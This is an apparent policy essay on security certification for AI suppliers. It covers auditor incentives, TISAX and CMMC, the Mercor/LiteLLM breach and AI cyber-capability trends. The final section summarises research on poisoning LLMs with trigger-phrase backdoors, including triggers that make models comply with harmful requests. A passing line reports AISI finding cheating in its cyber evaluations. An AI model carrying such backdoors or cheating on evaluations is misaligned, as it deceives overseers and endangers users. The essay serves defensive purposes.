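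Deletion is probably the hardest of these to verify, because a log showing that somebody deleted a file doesn't prove that nobody kept another copy. This is a practical concern for data vendors, since Mercor's own job advertisement listed a gap in deleting customer data.

Sampling makes the problem worse. If a share *p* of the records is false and the assessor checks *n* records at random, the chance of missing every false one is roughly (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a vendor's log lists 1,000 projects as deleted but copies of 20 still exist, so *p* is 2%. An assessor who checks 25 projects has about a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. Getting that chance below 5% would take about 150 checks. A buyer should therefore ask what the assessor found and how many records it checked.

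The guidelines also include some active tests. To see whether a company would notice tampering, auditors plant harmless anomalies, such as a model file that doesn't match its records, and check whether an alarm goes off and reaches the right team.

### How far an audit can rule out deception

Even a thorough assessor relies partly on what the supplier chooses to show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. These differ from RAND's security levels, which describe the attackers a company could withstand, so a very reliable audit could confirm that a developer's security is weak.

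At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which corresponds to the best current practice in AI, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust, and look at risks across the whole company.

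At level 4, auditors could rule out deception serious enough to change their conclusions. But Brundage and colleagues think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and pilot audits to develop them.

An AI label could offer only limited assurance in its early years. On-site verification under TISAX would catch many exaggerations and honest mistakes, but a host might hide a second copy of the weights on a system it never mentioned. The assessor could look for traces in network records, purchase orders and electricity use, although none of these would prove whether a second copy exists. A buyer that fears deliberate deception by a supplier shouldn't send it the weights, even if the supplier holds a label.

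### The supplier chooses and pays

TISAX aims to give a supplier the same result whichever assessor it chooses. Gleich assures suppliers that it does, because all assessors have the same contract with ENX and use the same criteria and methods. But the assessors compete for customers, so one that fails many suppliers may lose business to one that fails fewer.

TISAX prohibits some conflicts of interest. An audit firm may advise suppliers on how to improve their security, but it can't assess a company that it has advised or to which it is related.

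A supplier can still hide a failed attempt. According to Gleich, a company that does badly can treat the first assessment as practice, start again, and share only the successful result. Since it can also choose its assessor, it could presumably switch firms in the hope of finding a more lenient one. The audit firm DQS requires its clients to let it enter data from each assessment on the TISAX platform, which should leave ENX with some record, though buyers wouldn't necessarily see it. An AI scheme could prevent this by telling buyers how many assessments a supplier had begun since its last label, and with which firms.

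The best evidence on what happens when companies hire their own auditors comes from pollution control. The Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run there with the state's regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

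The new system assigned auditors to plants at random, rather than letting plants choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Engineers from independent institutions repeated some of the measurements at a random 20% of the plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, a pattern that honest errors wouldn't produce. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

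The last result is the most encouraging for a security label because it suggests that honest audits can change what companies do. But the experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to measure than security. Two engineers using the same instrument should get similar readings, while two competent assessors could honestly disagree about whether a host's process deserves a maturity rating of 2 or 3. Car makers may also watch their suppliers more closely than Gujarat's regulator watched its plants. The experiment is a strong reason to distrust the incentives, but it doesn't show that TISAX audits are as unreliable as the old pollution audits.

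### The allegations against Delve

In 2026 a dispute about Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications, raised the same question closer to AI. In the post *Delve*, an anonymous accuser called DeepDelver claimed that the company gave its customers fabricated evidence of board meetings, tests and processes that had never happened. DeepDelver also alleged that Delve in effect did the auditor's job by producing near-identical reports for outside firms to sign. According to the post, some of these firms presented themselves as American but were certification mills in India.

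IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusations about Delve's SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 work and discusses what would follow "if accurate". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve publicly disputed the claims and attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Three customers, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, announced they were moving to rival platforms. Their departure shows they had lost confidence or wanted to protect their reputations, but it doesn't prove the allegations.

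Delve's explanation of the similar text is plausible. Audit reports share a lot of standard wording, so similarity is weak evidence of fraud. But templates wouldn't explain records of a board meeting that never took place. That accusation should be fairly easy to check, because the people named in the minutes would know whether they had met.

The dispute reached AI's supply chain through LiteLLM, open-source software that lets programs use models from many different developers. TechCrunch's *Delve whistleblower strikes again, with alleged receipts about 'fake compliance'* reports that LiteLLM had used Delve for its security certifications before malware infected its open-source project. It also reports that DeepDelver published a video and Slack messages as further evidence. The infection doesn't show that LiteLLM's certifications were false, and an honest SOC 2 audit might not have prevented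 it. But a buyer that had relied on those certifications would have reason to ask who did the audit and what they examined.

IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may themselves face legal consequences. This could happen to an AI developer that accepted a data vendor's report without checking the firm that signed it.

TISAX would prevent some of the practices DeepDelver alleges. Only firms under contract to ENX can do the audits, and according to DQS's rules ENX alone decides which labels to grant, so a supplier couldn't get a label from an unknown firm with a mailbox address. TISAX's ban on auditing one's own clients would help less, because it applies to assessors, and a separate company could still prepare a supplier for its audit and refer it to an approved assessor that needs the business. An AI scheme should probably require suppliers to disclose who prepared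 them for the audit and forbid assessors to pay for referrals.

### Ways to check the assessor

Assignment of assessors by the scheme is the remedy with the best evidence, which comes from the Gujarat experiment. Suppliers would pay the scheme, which would choose an assessor at random from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest, and pay it a fixed price. Suppliers would lose some convenience, since they now compare assessors on price, language and how soon they can start. The scheme could reduce this inconvenience by drawing only from assessors who speak the supplier's language and are free within a set period.

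The fixed price has to cover a proper audit. If it is too low, a randomly chosen assessor has as much reason to cut corners as one the supplier picked. Because the label protects developers' secrets, they could pay part of the cost, preferably through a common fund so that no assessor depends on one developer's approval.

The scheme could also have a second assessor repeat part of a random sample of audits. If it re-audits a share *f* of them, and a re-audit always exposes a false report, an assessor who files *k* false reports escapes detection with probability (1 − *f*)ᵏ. At a 10% re-audit rate, an assessor has a 90% chance of escaping detection after one false report but only about a 12% chance after 20, so re-audits would work best against habitual leniency. Deterring a single false report that earned an assessor €10,000 would take a penalty of more than €100,000, because the assessor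 would have only a 10% chance of paying it. An audit firm would usually lose more than that if it lost its approval.

The second assessor should concentrate on questions with clear answers, such as whether former employees still have accounts or whether the limit on outgoing data is switched on. Otherwise an honest difference of opinion could look like misconduct.

ENX already supervises its assessors in other ways. DQS's clients must allow ENX to attend audits as a witness, and they can reject an assessor only for a conflict of interest or evidence of improper conduct. *Driving Global Consistency in Cyber Security Assessments* (Magić, 2026) adds that ENX brings all the audit firms together every three months to agree on how to apply the requirements. The ENX Association also says that it continuously monitors the quality of audits in its sister scheme for vehicle cyber security. These measures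 should make assessors more consistent. But an assessor will behave well while an ENX witness is watching, so a surprise re-audit would be a better test of honesty.

A buyer that relies on a false label may have no contract with the assessor, because the supplier hired the assessor. The scheme's terms could give buyers a direct right to compensation, which would give assessors more to lose from carelessness, though a buyer would still have to prove that the bad audit caused its loss. The theft of a frontier model could cost far more than any audit firm or its insurer could pay. Unlimited liability might drive careful firms out of the market, so it seems better to cap compensation for honest mistakes and leave it uncapped for deliberate falsehoods.

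A public register of approved, suspended and expelled assessors is cheap and would help buyers spot an unknown firm. Someone else still has to find the misconduct, so a register can supplement re-audits but can't replace them.

California's Assembly Bill 1405, as drafted in 2025, would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would publish their details and accept reports of misconduct. Illinois House Bill 3506, introduced the same year, would require large developers to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether they had followed their own safety and security protocol. Developers in Illinois would therefore still hire their own auditors, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Neither bill was aimed at the data vendors and hosts that supply developers.

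Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees the accountants of listed companies. This non-profit body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and its standards would need government approval. They also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable firm, and wait before moving between audit work and the industry in either direction. They consider it urgent to explore other ways of paying auditors.

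Developers could write random assignment of assessors and re-audits into an industry scheme's rules without waiting for a new public body. They could do this from the start, when no assessor yet has business to lose. ENX would find it harder now, after ten years of letting suppliers choose their own assessors.

### Whether enough assessors exist

An AI scheme may need fewer auditors than expected. Suppose it covers 200 suppliers, each needing 36 days of audit work every three years. That is 2,400 days a year, enough work for 16 full-time auditors who each spend 150 days a year on audits. Re-auditing 10% of suppliers in full would take two more. These figures are invented, but even with five times as many suppliers, the scheme would need fewer than 100 auditors. Magić writes that TISAX already relies on hundreds.

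The shortage is more likely to be of expertise. Many TISAX auditors could judge whether a data vendor closes old accounts or keeps proper records, but few are likely to have experience with the clusters that run frontier models or with finding altered examples in a training set. Brundage and colleagues say that one of the most urgent challenges is to increase the number of auditors quickly without lowering their quality. They suggest that firms without all the necessary skills form consortia or subcontract, and propose an accreditation programme with tiers and specialisms.

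Audits for an AI supplier label would suit a mixed team, in which an experienced TISAX auditor assesses the general processes and a specialist tests the storage that holds the weights. The scheme could start with data vendors, whose security is closer to that of an ordinary company, and accredit assessors for weights hosts once enough specialists had trained.

Independence rules would make specialist auditors scarcer. The people who know most about protecting weights tend to work for developers and cloud hosts, and a waiting period would keep them from auditing their former employers while their knowledge was most current. Random assignment also works less well with a small pool of auditors. If only three firms can audit a weights host and one is known to be lenient, every host has a one-in-three chance of getting that firm. Re-audits would therefore matter most in the scheme's first years,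 when the pool would be smallest.

### Keeping the auditor from becoming a leak

An assessor that visits several data vendors and hosts could learn a lot about rival developers. It would also know where each supplier's defences were weakest, which could be more useful to a thief than any single document. Gleich describes some protections in TISAX. A supplier that doesn't want to send sensitive evidence can show it to the assessor on site, even in a level 2 assessment, and the assessor never uploads the detailed findings to ENX's platform.

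Supervising the assessors also risks exposing confidential information to competitors. DQS's rules allow ENX, representatives of its members, and government authorities full access to audit records when necessary or legally required. In an AI scheme run by developers, the members' representatives would work for competing companies, and reviewing a complaint about an audit could show them which abilities a rival was paying a vendor to train. The scheme should assign such reviews to its own staff or an outside body, and prevent developers' employees from seeing one another's records.

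Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most sensitive information, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. If the material is too sensitive even for them, an AI system could analyse or summarise it for the auditors. This might work for thousands of pages of annotators' instructions if the auditors only need to know whether the supplier marked and stored them correctly. But the auditors would have to choose or test the AI system, because a supplier that controlled it could control the summary.

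An assessor seldom needs to see the model weights to audit their security. It can inspect permissions, keys and network settings without opening the weight file, and use a dummy file to test whether anyone can copy the real one. The assessor's notes are harder to protect, because it needs them to write the report and defend its findings. The supplier could lend the assessor a laptop that stays in the building, let it take away only the finished report, and keep the notes under seal in case of a re-audit. If the notes have to leave the building, the assessor's own systems should meet at least the security level it is auditing the supplier for.

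## How long a label stays true

An audit records what an assessor found on particular days. The buyer then relies on the label for months or years, assuming that the supplier still works the same way and faces similar attackers. If labels last three years and renewal dates are evenly spread, the average label is 18 months old when a buyer looks at it.

### What happens between audits

| Scheme | What the evidence covers | How long it counts | Check in between |
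|---|---|---|---|
| TISAX | The supplier's security at the time of the audit | Up to three years | The supplier must report harmful changes to ENX |
| CMMC Level 2 | The supplier's security at the time of the assessment | Three years | A senior official affirms compliance every year |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether controls worked over a past period | No fixed term; the opinion covers only that period | None |
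| FedRAMP's newer process, 20x | Current settings, largely through automated evidence | As long as the provider keeps supplying acceptable evidence | Repeated automated checks |

ENX's *TISAX Participation General Terms and Conditions* (2018) limit a result's validity to 36 months. The requirements behind the label can be much older than that, because the assessor uses the version of the ISA in force when the supplier orders the audit. ENX now plans to publish a new version every summer. Magić expects companies to skip several versions between audits, because the labels will last as long as before.

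If a company orders its audit in December 2026 and finishes it in January 2027, its label could last until January 2030. The requirements it was audited against date from October 2023, and four newer versions would have come into force by the time the label expires. A buyer comparing two valid labels would therefore need to know which version each supplier passed.

CMMC's requirements change less often. The federal rule, *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024), ties Level 2 to the February 2020 edition of the NIST requirements, so suppliers face the same list until the Defense Department amends the rule. The three-year validity period starts when the supplier first gets its status, even if that status is conditional, so a supplier that takes the full 180 days to close its gaps has about two and a half years left.

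A senior official responsible for the company's compliance submits the yearly affirmation. Under the acquisition rule in the Federal Register, subcontractors must submit affirmations too. An affirmation costs little and makes a named person answerable, but the official may not know that an engineer changed a setting during the year.

### Suppliers that change faster than their labels

A company hosting model weights may add a cluster, move a customer to another building or hire a new maintenance contractor within months of its audit, whereas a car-seat factory may run the same systems for years. A data vendor may take on a new annotation firm for a single project.

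If a supplier makes important changes at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that it has made none after *t* years is e^(−*rt*). After 18 months, that chance is 47% for a supplier that averages one such change every two years and 5% for one that averages two a year. These rates are invented, but they show why a certification period that suits a factory may be too long for an AI host.

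According to Gleich, a TISAX label may expire early if the company moves or opens new locations. A supplier that relocates after its audit has to ask the same assessor for a "scope extension assessment", which can reuse earlier results but doesn't make the label last longer. This works well when a change involves a new address. But if a host doubled its computing capacity inside a building the assessor had already visited, someone would have to decide whether the change mattered.

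### How quickly AI is improving at cyberattacks

A supplier that changes nothing can still become easier to steal from, because attackers get better tools. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has measured how quickly those models are improving at cyberattacks.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* compares models with human experts on self-contained tasks, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates of how long the rest would take. A model's "time horizon" is the expert time needed for a task that the model would have an 80% chance of completing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

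In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it put the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.7 months. Two later models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did much better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't tell whether they marked a new, faster trend.

The table shows how much the horizon would grow during a label's life if either doubling time continued.

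| Time since the audit | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 12 months | 2.8 times | 5.9 times |
| 36 months | 23 times | About 200 times |

The last row is the least reliable. AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction, and three years is more than twice the period used to make the 4.7-month estimate. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and few people have been timed on them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so the test was too easy to show the limit of its ability. However, leaving out any single earlier model changes the 4.7-month estimate only slightly, to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

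AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. In summer 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported results with a limit of 50 million tokens. The best models' horizon rose from roughly 2 hours to 14, and the trend for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. Someone trying to steal frontier weights would have little reason to stop at 2.5 million tokens, so the higher limit is probably the better guide for a label.

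None of these tasks involves breaking into a well-defended data centre. In AISI's more realistic tests, models that already have access attack small simulated company networks with no active defenders. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in 6 of 10 attempts and another in 3 of 10. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is another reason to treat the scores as approximate.

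Developers can restrict access to their most capable models, but this may not protect suppliers for long. AISI found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was 6 to 10 months. On these figures, a criminal could be running a model as capable as today's best before a label issued today is a year old.

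### What stronger attackers do to a security level

RAND defines its attackers largely by their people, time and money, so better tools can make an attacker stronger without moving it into a higher category. If AI lets the lone professional whom SL2 is meant to stop do work that used to take a criminal syndicate, a host whose controls still work as they did at the audit no longer meets SL2.

A scheme could instead define SL2 by a fixed set of attack skills. The host would then keep its level, but many more people would have those skills, so the buyer would have to update its contracts to ask for SL3. Under the first approach, the scheme has to update its requirements instead. RAND's definitions fit that approach better, and it would also be easier for buyers, since one committee can revise a catalogue more quickly than dozens of companies can renegotiate contracts.

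The AISI figures can't show when a level should change. A sixfold increase in the horizon doesn't make an attacker six times as strong, because a theft may also depend on bribing an employee or getting into a building. Defenders can also use the same models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers exploit them.

Controls also lose their value at different speeds. A limit on outgoing data slows the copying of weights regardless of the attacker's skill, provided the attacker can't bypass it. But a host's two-week delay in installing security updates could go from acceptable to dangerous if AI models become able to exploit new flaws within hours.

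An AI scheme could therefore keep a three-year cycle for general processes and repeat its attack tests every year. CMMC Level 3 requires suppliers to run penetration tests at least once a year or when they make significant security changes. It also requires them to review their defences every year, or in response to new threat information or a relevant incident. These duties fall on the supplier, and new threat information alone doesn't change its certification status.

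### Events that should trigger an early review

TISAX participants must tell ENX about any change to their operations or technology that could undermine the basis of a successful audit, and describe its possible effects, preferably before they make the change. If the change would alter the result, the participant needs a new audit, and ENX may invalidate the old one. ENX may also check a sample of 2% of each audit firm's TISAX work every year, and can annul a result if it has reasonable doubts about its accuracy, whether or not the participant was at fault.

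These terms leave two gaps that would matter for AI. The supplier must report the change to ENX but has no duty to tell the buyer. The clause also concerns changes in the supplier's own situation, and does not mention a break-in or a stronger attacker.

CMMC relies less on suppliers reporting themselves. Its programme office can investigate a doubtful status after a report from an assessor or anyone else who knows the company's security. If government assessors then find that the company doesn't comply, their result overrides the existing status, and the company can't win new contracts at that level until it earns a new status. An AI scheme could accept such reports too, since an annotator may know that a vendor is sharing passwords long before an assessor does.

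The table below is a proposal for an AI label.

| Event | Who reports it | To whom | Effect on the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in affecting the audited systems | Supplier, within 72 hours | Affected buyers and the scheme | Review of the controls that failed; suspension if the risk continues |
| New hosting site or cluster | Supplier, before moving any weights | The scheme, which tells buyers | The label excludes the new site until an assessor has checked it |
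| New subcontractor with access to the asset | Supplier, before granting access | The buyer and the scheme | The supplier shows the subcontractor's label or an audit |
| More capable model under the same controls | Developer | The host | The label stays valid, but the developer may require a higher level |
| Revised estimate of attackers' abilities | The scheme | All suppliers and buyers | A deadline for meeting the new requirements |

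The 72-hour limit comes from the defence department's existing rule on cyber incidents. A supplier should lose its label for hiding a break-in, but not automatically for having one, because automatic loss would give suppliers a strong reason to keep quiet. The scheme would need to state both rules in its terms, since a supplier that has just found an intruder will want to know what will happen to its label.

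When a model becomes more capable, the developer has to report the change, because the host may see only a large encrypted file. AISI's newer Mythos Preview results came from a later version of the same model, so a developer shouldn't wait for a new product name before reconsidering its security level. A developer that doesn't want to reveal that the model exists can tell the host that the file now needs SL4 without explaining why. If the host only has SL3, the developer has to keep the new version elsewhere.

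The scheme's operators would have to decide when new evidence about attackers justifies new requirements. They could review the evidence every six months, using published measurements, such as AISI's, and reports of real attacks. Suppliers could have until their next yearly test to meet most new requirements. If a new technique defeated an essential control, the operators could set a deadline of weeks and suspend the labels of suppliers that missed it.

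Early reviews would require more auditors, though perhaps not many. Suppose 200 suppliers each have one six-day partial review a year. Eight auditors could do those 1,200 days of work if each spent 150 days a year on audits.

### Continuous monitoring and its risks

Continuous monitoring could alert the buyer to some changes within minutes instead of at the next audit. A host's systems could automatically report whether the limit on outgoing data is switched on, how many accounts can read the weights and whether the latest security updates are installed. But software can't easily detect that two employees approve each other's requests without reading them, so the host would still need interviews and visits.

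Someone also has to respond to the alarms. CMMC Level 3 requires a security operations centre that works around the clock, although staff may be remote or on call. Keeping one person on duty for all 168 hours of a week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before holidays and illness. A large cloud host could easily afford this. A five-person data vendor would need its entire staff to cover the shifts, so it would do better to work inside an environment that the developer or a larger company monitors.

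The monitoring system can also give an attacker a way in. Monitoring software often has wide access to the machines it monitors, and central records from every host would show a thief where a control had just been switched off. CMMC covers part of this problem by including systems that provide security functions in the assessment. It may also cover outside companies that handle a supplier's logs or configuration data.

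A safer design would send only short, signed status messages over a one-way connection, so the recipient could not send commands back. The connection's speed matters because an intruder could hide stolen weights among the messages. At 10 megabytes a second, which is enough for detailed logs, an intruder could send out a one-terabyte file in about 28 hours, while at one kilobyte a second it would take about 32 years. Buyers would see the status of the controls that protect their own assets, and the detailed logs would stay with the host for the assessor to inspect.

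The host would still control the software that produces the readings and could make it report that everything is fine. So during a visit, the assessor should have the host switch off a security control on a test system and check that the alarm reaches the buyer.

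## Where suppliers of training data differ

AI developers are well placed to demand security certification from their training data suppliers, because the largest vendors depend on a few developers. Mercor earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build foundation models, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. But data vendors are hard to audit. Their experts often work from home, and a dataset that no outsider has seen may still contain examples that damage the model trained on it.

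### What a data vendor holds

Many vendors sell practice environments for reinforcement learning as well as their experts' examples and ratings. In these environments, a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its grades. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a developer that wants its model to make better slides. The vendor might build a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in and hire consultants or designers to write the grading rules. A rival can learn more from these rules, or from the developer's own instructions, than from the finished examples.

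The vendor also keeps its experts' identity documents, payment details and recorded interviews, which attract ordinary criminals.

A developer may also give a vendor's staff logins to its rating tools or to an unreleased model. The developer's systems will treat anyone who steals one of these logins as an authorised user.

### The Mercor breach

The breach at Mercor in spring 2026 began with outside software, the open-source library LiteLLM. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) that their automated system for building and publishing new versions ran a security scanner called Trivy without specifying a version. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, which could read the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM because every step of the process shared one environment.

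The attackers used those credentials to upload two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public repository where programmers download Python software. These versions searched any machine they were installed on for passwords, keys and other credentials, and sent what they found to the attackers.

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) dates the upload to 27 March, but Dholakia and Jaff and NHS Digital (2026), the English health service's technology body, date it to 24 March. The earlier date is almost certainly right, since LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) includes entries about the incident from 25 March. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while NHS Digital's times imply three hours. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026) gives the number of affected organisations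 in its title, but its summary is AI-generated.

Mercor told its staff about the incident on 31 March. A group using the name of Lapsus$, an older extortion gang, then offered to sell what it said was Mercor's data. The table separates Mercor's early statements from other people's claims.

| Question | What Mercor had confirmed by early April | What others claimed |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers get in? | The LiteLLM attack had affected its systems | Lapsus$ claimed the break-in as its own |
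| How much did they take? | No figure | Lapsus$ claimed about 4 terabytes |
| What did they take? | No details | Source code, a user database, interview videos and identity documents |
| How many people's data? | No figure | A lawsuit put it at more than 40,000 |
| Did they get clients' training secrets? | No details | Unconfirmed online reports suggested that they might have |

The hackers apparently had some of Mercor's data. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, relays a TechCrunch report that the published samples included what looked like Slack messages, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The total amount of data exposed is much less certain. The Next Web wrote that Mercor itself had found about four terabytes exposed, but TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked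 Data Breach* (2026) reported two days later that Mercor hadn't validated that figure. TechRepublic's version is probably safer, because The Next Web attributes its breakdown of the data to court filings and the hackers.

Mercor's clients responded differently to its data breach. Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED's article *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach Puts AI Industry Secrets* (2026). OpenAI continued its projects while investigating whether the breach had exposed its training data, and said that its users' data was unaffected. Anthropic declined to comment, according to Bindley's *USA: AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (2026). WIRED also reported that it was unclear whether the exposed data would help a competitor much.

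By late April, Mercor faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. Bindley reports allegations that the breach exposed recorded job interviews, facial biometric data and screenshots of workers' computers. Some plaintiffs also object to Mercor's ordinary practices, claiming that it monitors contractors' computers, shares the results with clients, and trains clients' models on material that other companies may own. Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

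The breach doesn't seem to have hurt Mercor's business much. Meta still hadn't resumed work in July, but 茄子 reports that Mercor's revenue for the first half of the year was $614 million, more than in all of 2025. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was discussing an investment at twice its previous valuation. Developers may have decided that the breach was limited, or needed the data too much to leave. The threat of losing customers after a breach therefore looks too weak to replace a security condition in the contract.

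### Whether a label could have helped

Public reports don't identify which of Mercor's systems installed the malicious software or what the stolen credentials gave access to, so nobody outside the investigation can be sure what would have stopped the attackers. Outsiders can still ask which of a label's requirements would have applied.

The first difference is the scope of the audit. An audit limited to the platform where experts submit their work could miss the Slack messages and support tickets that the hackers appear to have obtained. Staff discuss projects in such tools, and WIRED describes a Slack channel devoted to a single Meta project. The label should therefore cover messaging, ticketing, backups and recordings.

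A rule on software dependencies could have prevented the infection. Suppose a company's systems download the newest version of LiteLLM 50 times a day, at random moments. The chance that at least one download falls within a given 40-minute window is 1 − (1 − 40/1440)⁵⁰, or about 76%. If the company accepts only versions at least a week old, the chance is zero, as long as somebody discovers the problem within the week. Security fixes would also arrive a week late, so the rule needs an exception for urgent ones.

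Companies can also "pin" their dependencies by naming the exact version of each to install. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* (2026), a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM as saying that customers who ran its official packaged version were unaffected because that version pinned its dependencies. An assessor can quickly check for pinning by reading the configuration files and asking who last overrode them.

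Digital signatures, another defence, also have limits. After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers planned to sign each release, but on 21 October its own release system built, signed and published another malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Checking the signature wouldn't have helped, because it was genuine. A waiting period would have helped, because LiteLLM withdrew the version the same day. The certifications LiteLLM had obtained through Delve hadn't prevented the March attack either.

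Keeping clients' data separate would have limited the damage if the attackers did reach it. When a vendor stores each client's projects under separate accounts and encryption keys, credentials stolen from one project don't give access to other clients' data. An assessor could test this by using one project's login to try to read another client's files. The vendor's administrators would still need wider access, so their credentials should work only for short periods and with a colleague's approval.

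Separation also concerns what the vendor itself does with a client's material. In December 2026, Куликова reported in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that the founders of Micro1 and Scale AI, which compete with Mercor for contracts, had criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients. Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it had such clients, which he said accounted for less than 1% of revenue, but denied that it was helping them copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. ChinaTalk found at least nine American companies that help Chinese developers build better models.

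Security certification can't determine whether a vendor may work for a developer's competitors, but an assessor could check whether grading rules written for one client appear in another client's project. The contract would have to specify who owns those rules, because a vendor may reasonably want to reuse a practice environment that it designed itself.

Separation isn't always enough to reassure a client. According to Livemint's *Scale AI layoffs*, several longtime customers, including rivals of Meta, stopped working with Scale AI after Meta bought nearly half of it. A developer should therefore ask for advance notice of any change in a vendor's ownership, even if the technical controls stay the same.

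The last requirement is fast notification. Mercor messaged its staff a week after the malicious versions appeared. It may have warned clients privately before then, and the date it discovered the infection isn't public. Schubert Jonckheer & Kolbe, a law firm looking for plaintiffs, claimed in its *PRIVACY ALERT* (2026) on 9 April that Mercor hadn't yet reported the attack to state attorneys general. Later that month, Mercor said it was informing affected groups "as we have findings", according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

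A developer shouldn't have to wait for an investigation's findings before it hears about a breach. If it learns on the first day that malicious software ran on a vendor's systems, it can cancel the vendor's logins and stop sending instructions, even if nobody yet knows what the attackers took. The vendor would need an up-to-date list of its software to answer a question like "do you use LiteLLM?" within hours. Fast notification could have kept the thieves from using a login to get more instructions, though it wouldn't have recovered any already stolen.

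### How few poisoned documents it takes

Data poisoning differs from theft because the attacker changes the data instead of copying it. The attacker often aims to plant a "backdoor", a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model's input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much poisoned data it takes to make a model write normally until it sees a trigger phrase and then produce gibberish (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, mixing in documents that contained ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then gibberish.

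Inserting 250 poisoned documents into the training data was enough to backdoor models of all four sizes, while 100 weren't reliably enough. The largest model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, yet the backdoor worked about as well as in the smallest model. This is evidence against the assumption, often made in earlier work, that an attacker needs to control a fixed percentage of the data.

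A label certifying that a high percentage of the data is clean therefore offers little reassurance. If a vendor proved that 99.99% of ten million documents were clean, the remaining 0.01% would still be 1,000 documents, four times the 250 that the attack needed. One contractor writing ten examples a day could produce 250 in five working weeks.

The researchers also tested fine-tuning, the later stage of training for which developers buy much of their expert-written data. They tried to make models comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

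These results may not apply to frontier models, which are much larger than 13 billion parameters and may need more than 250 poisoned documents. Teaching a model to write subtly insecure code may also be harder than teaching it to produce gibberish, and later training may weaken a backdoor. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, poisoned 0.1% of the early training data of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after further training to make the models helpful and harmless, but the fourth, which tried to make the models obey harmful requests, did not.

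The evidence supports treating integrity as a serious requirement for data vendors, though it does not show that anyone has poisoned a frontier model this way. It also supports requiring checks on small jobs, since a vendor that supplies a tiny share of a developer's data could still supply enough poisoned examples to affect the model.

### What provenance records and sampling add

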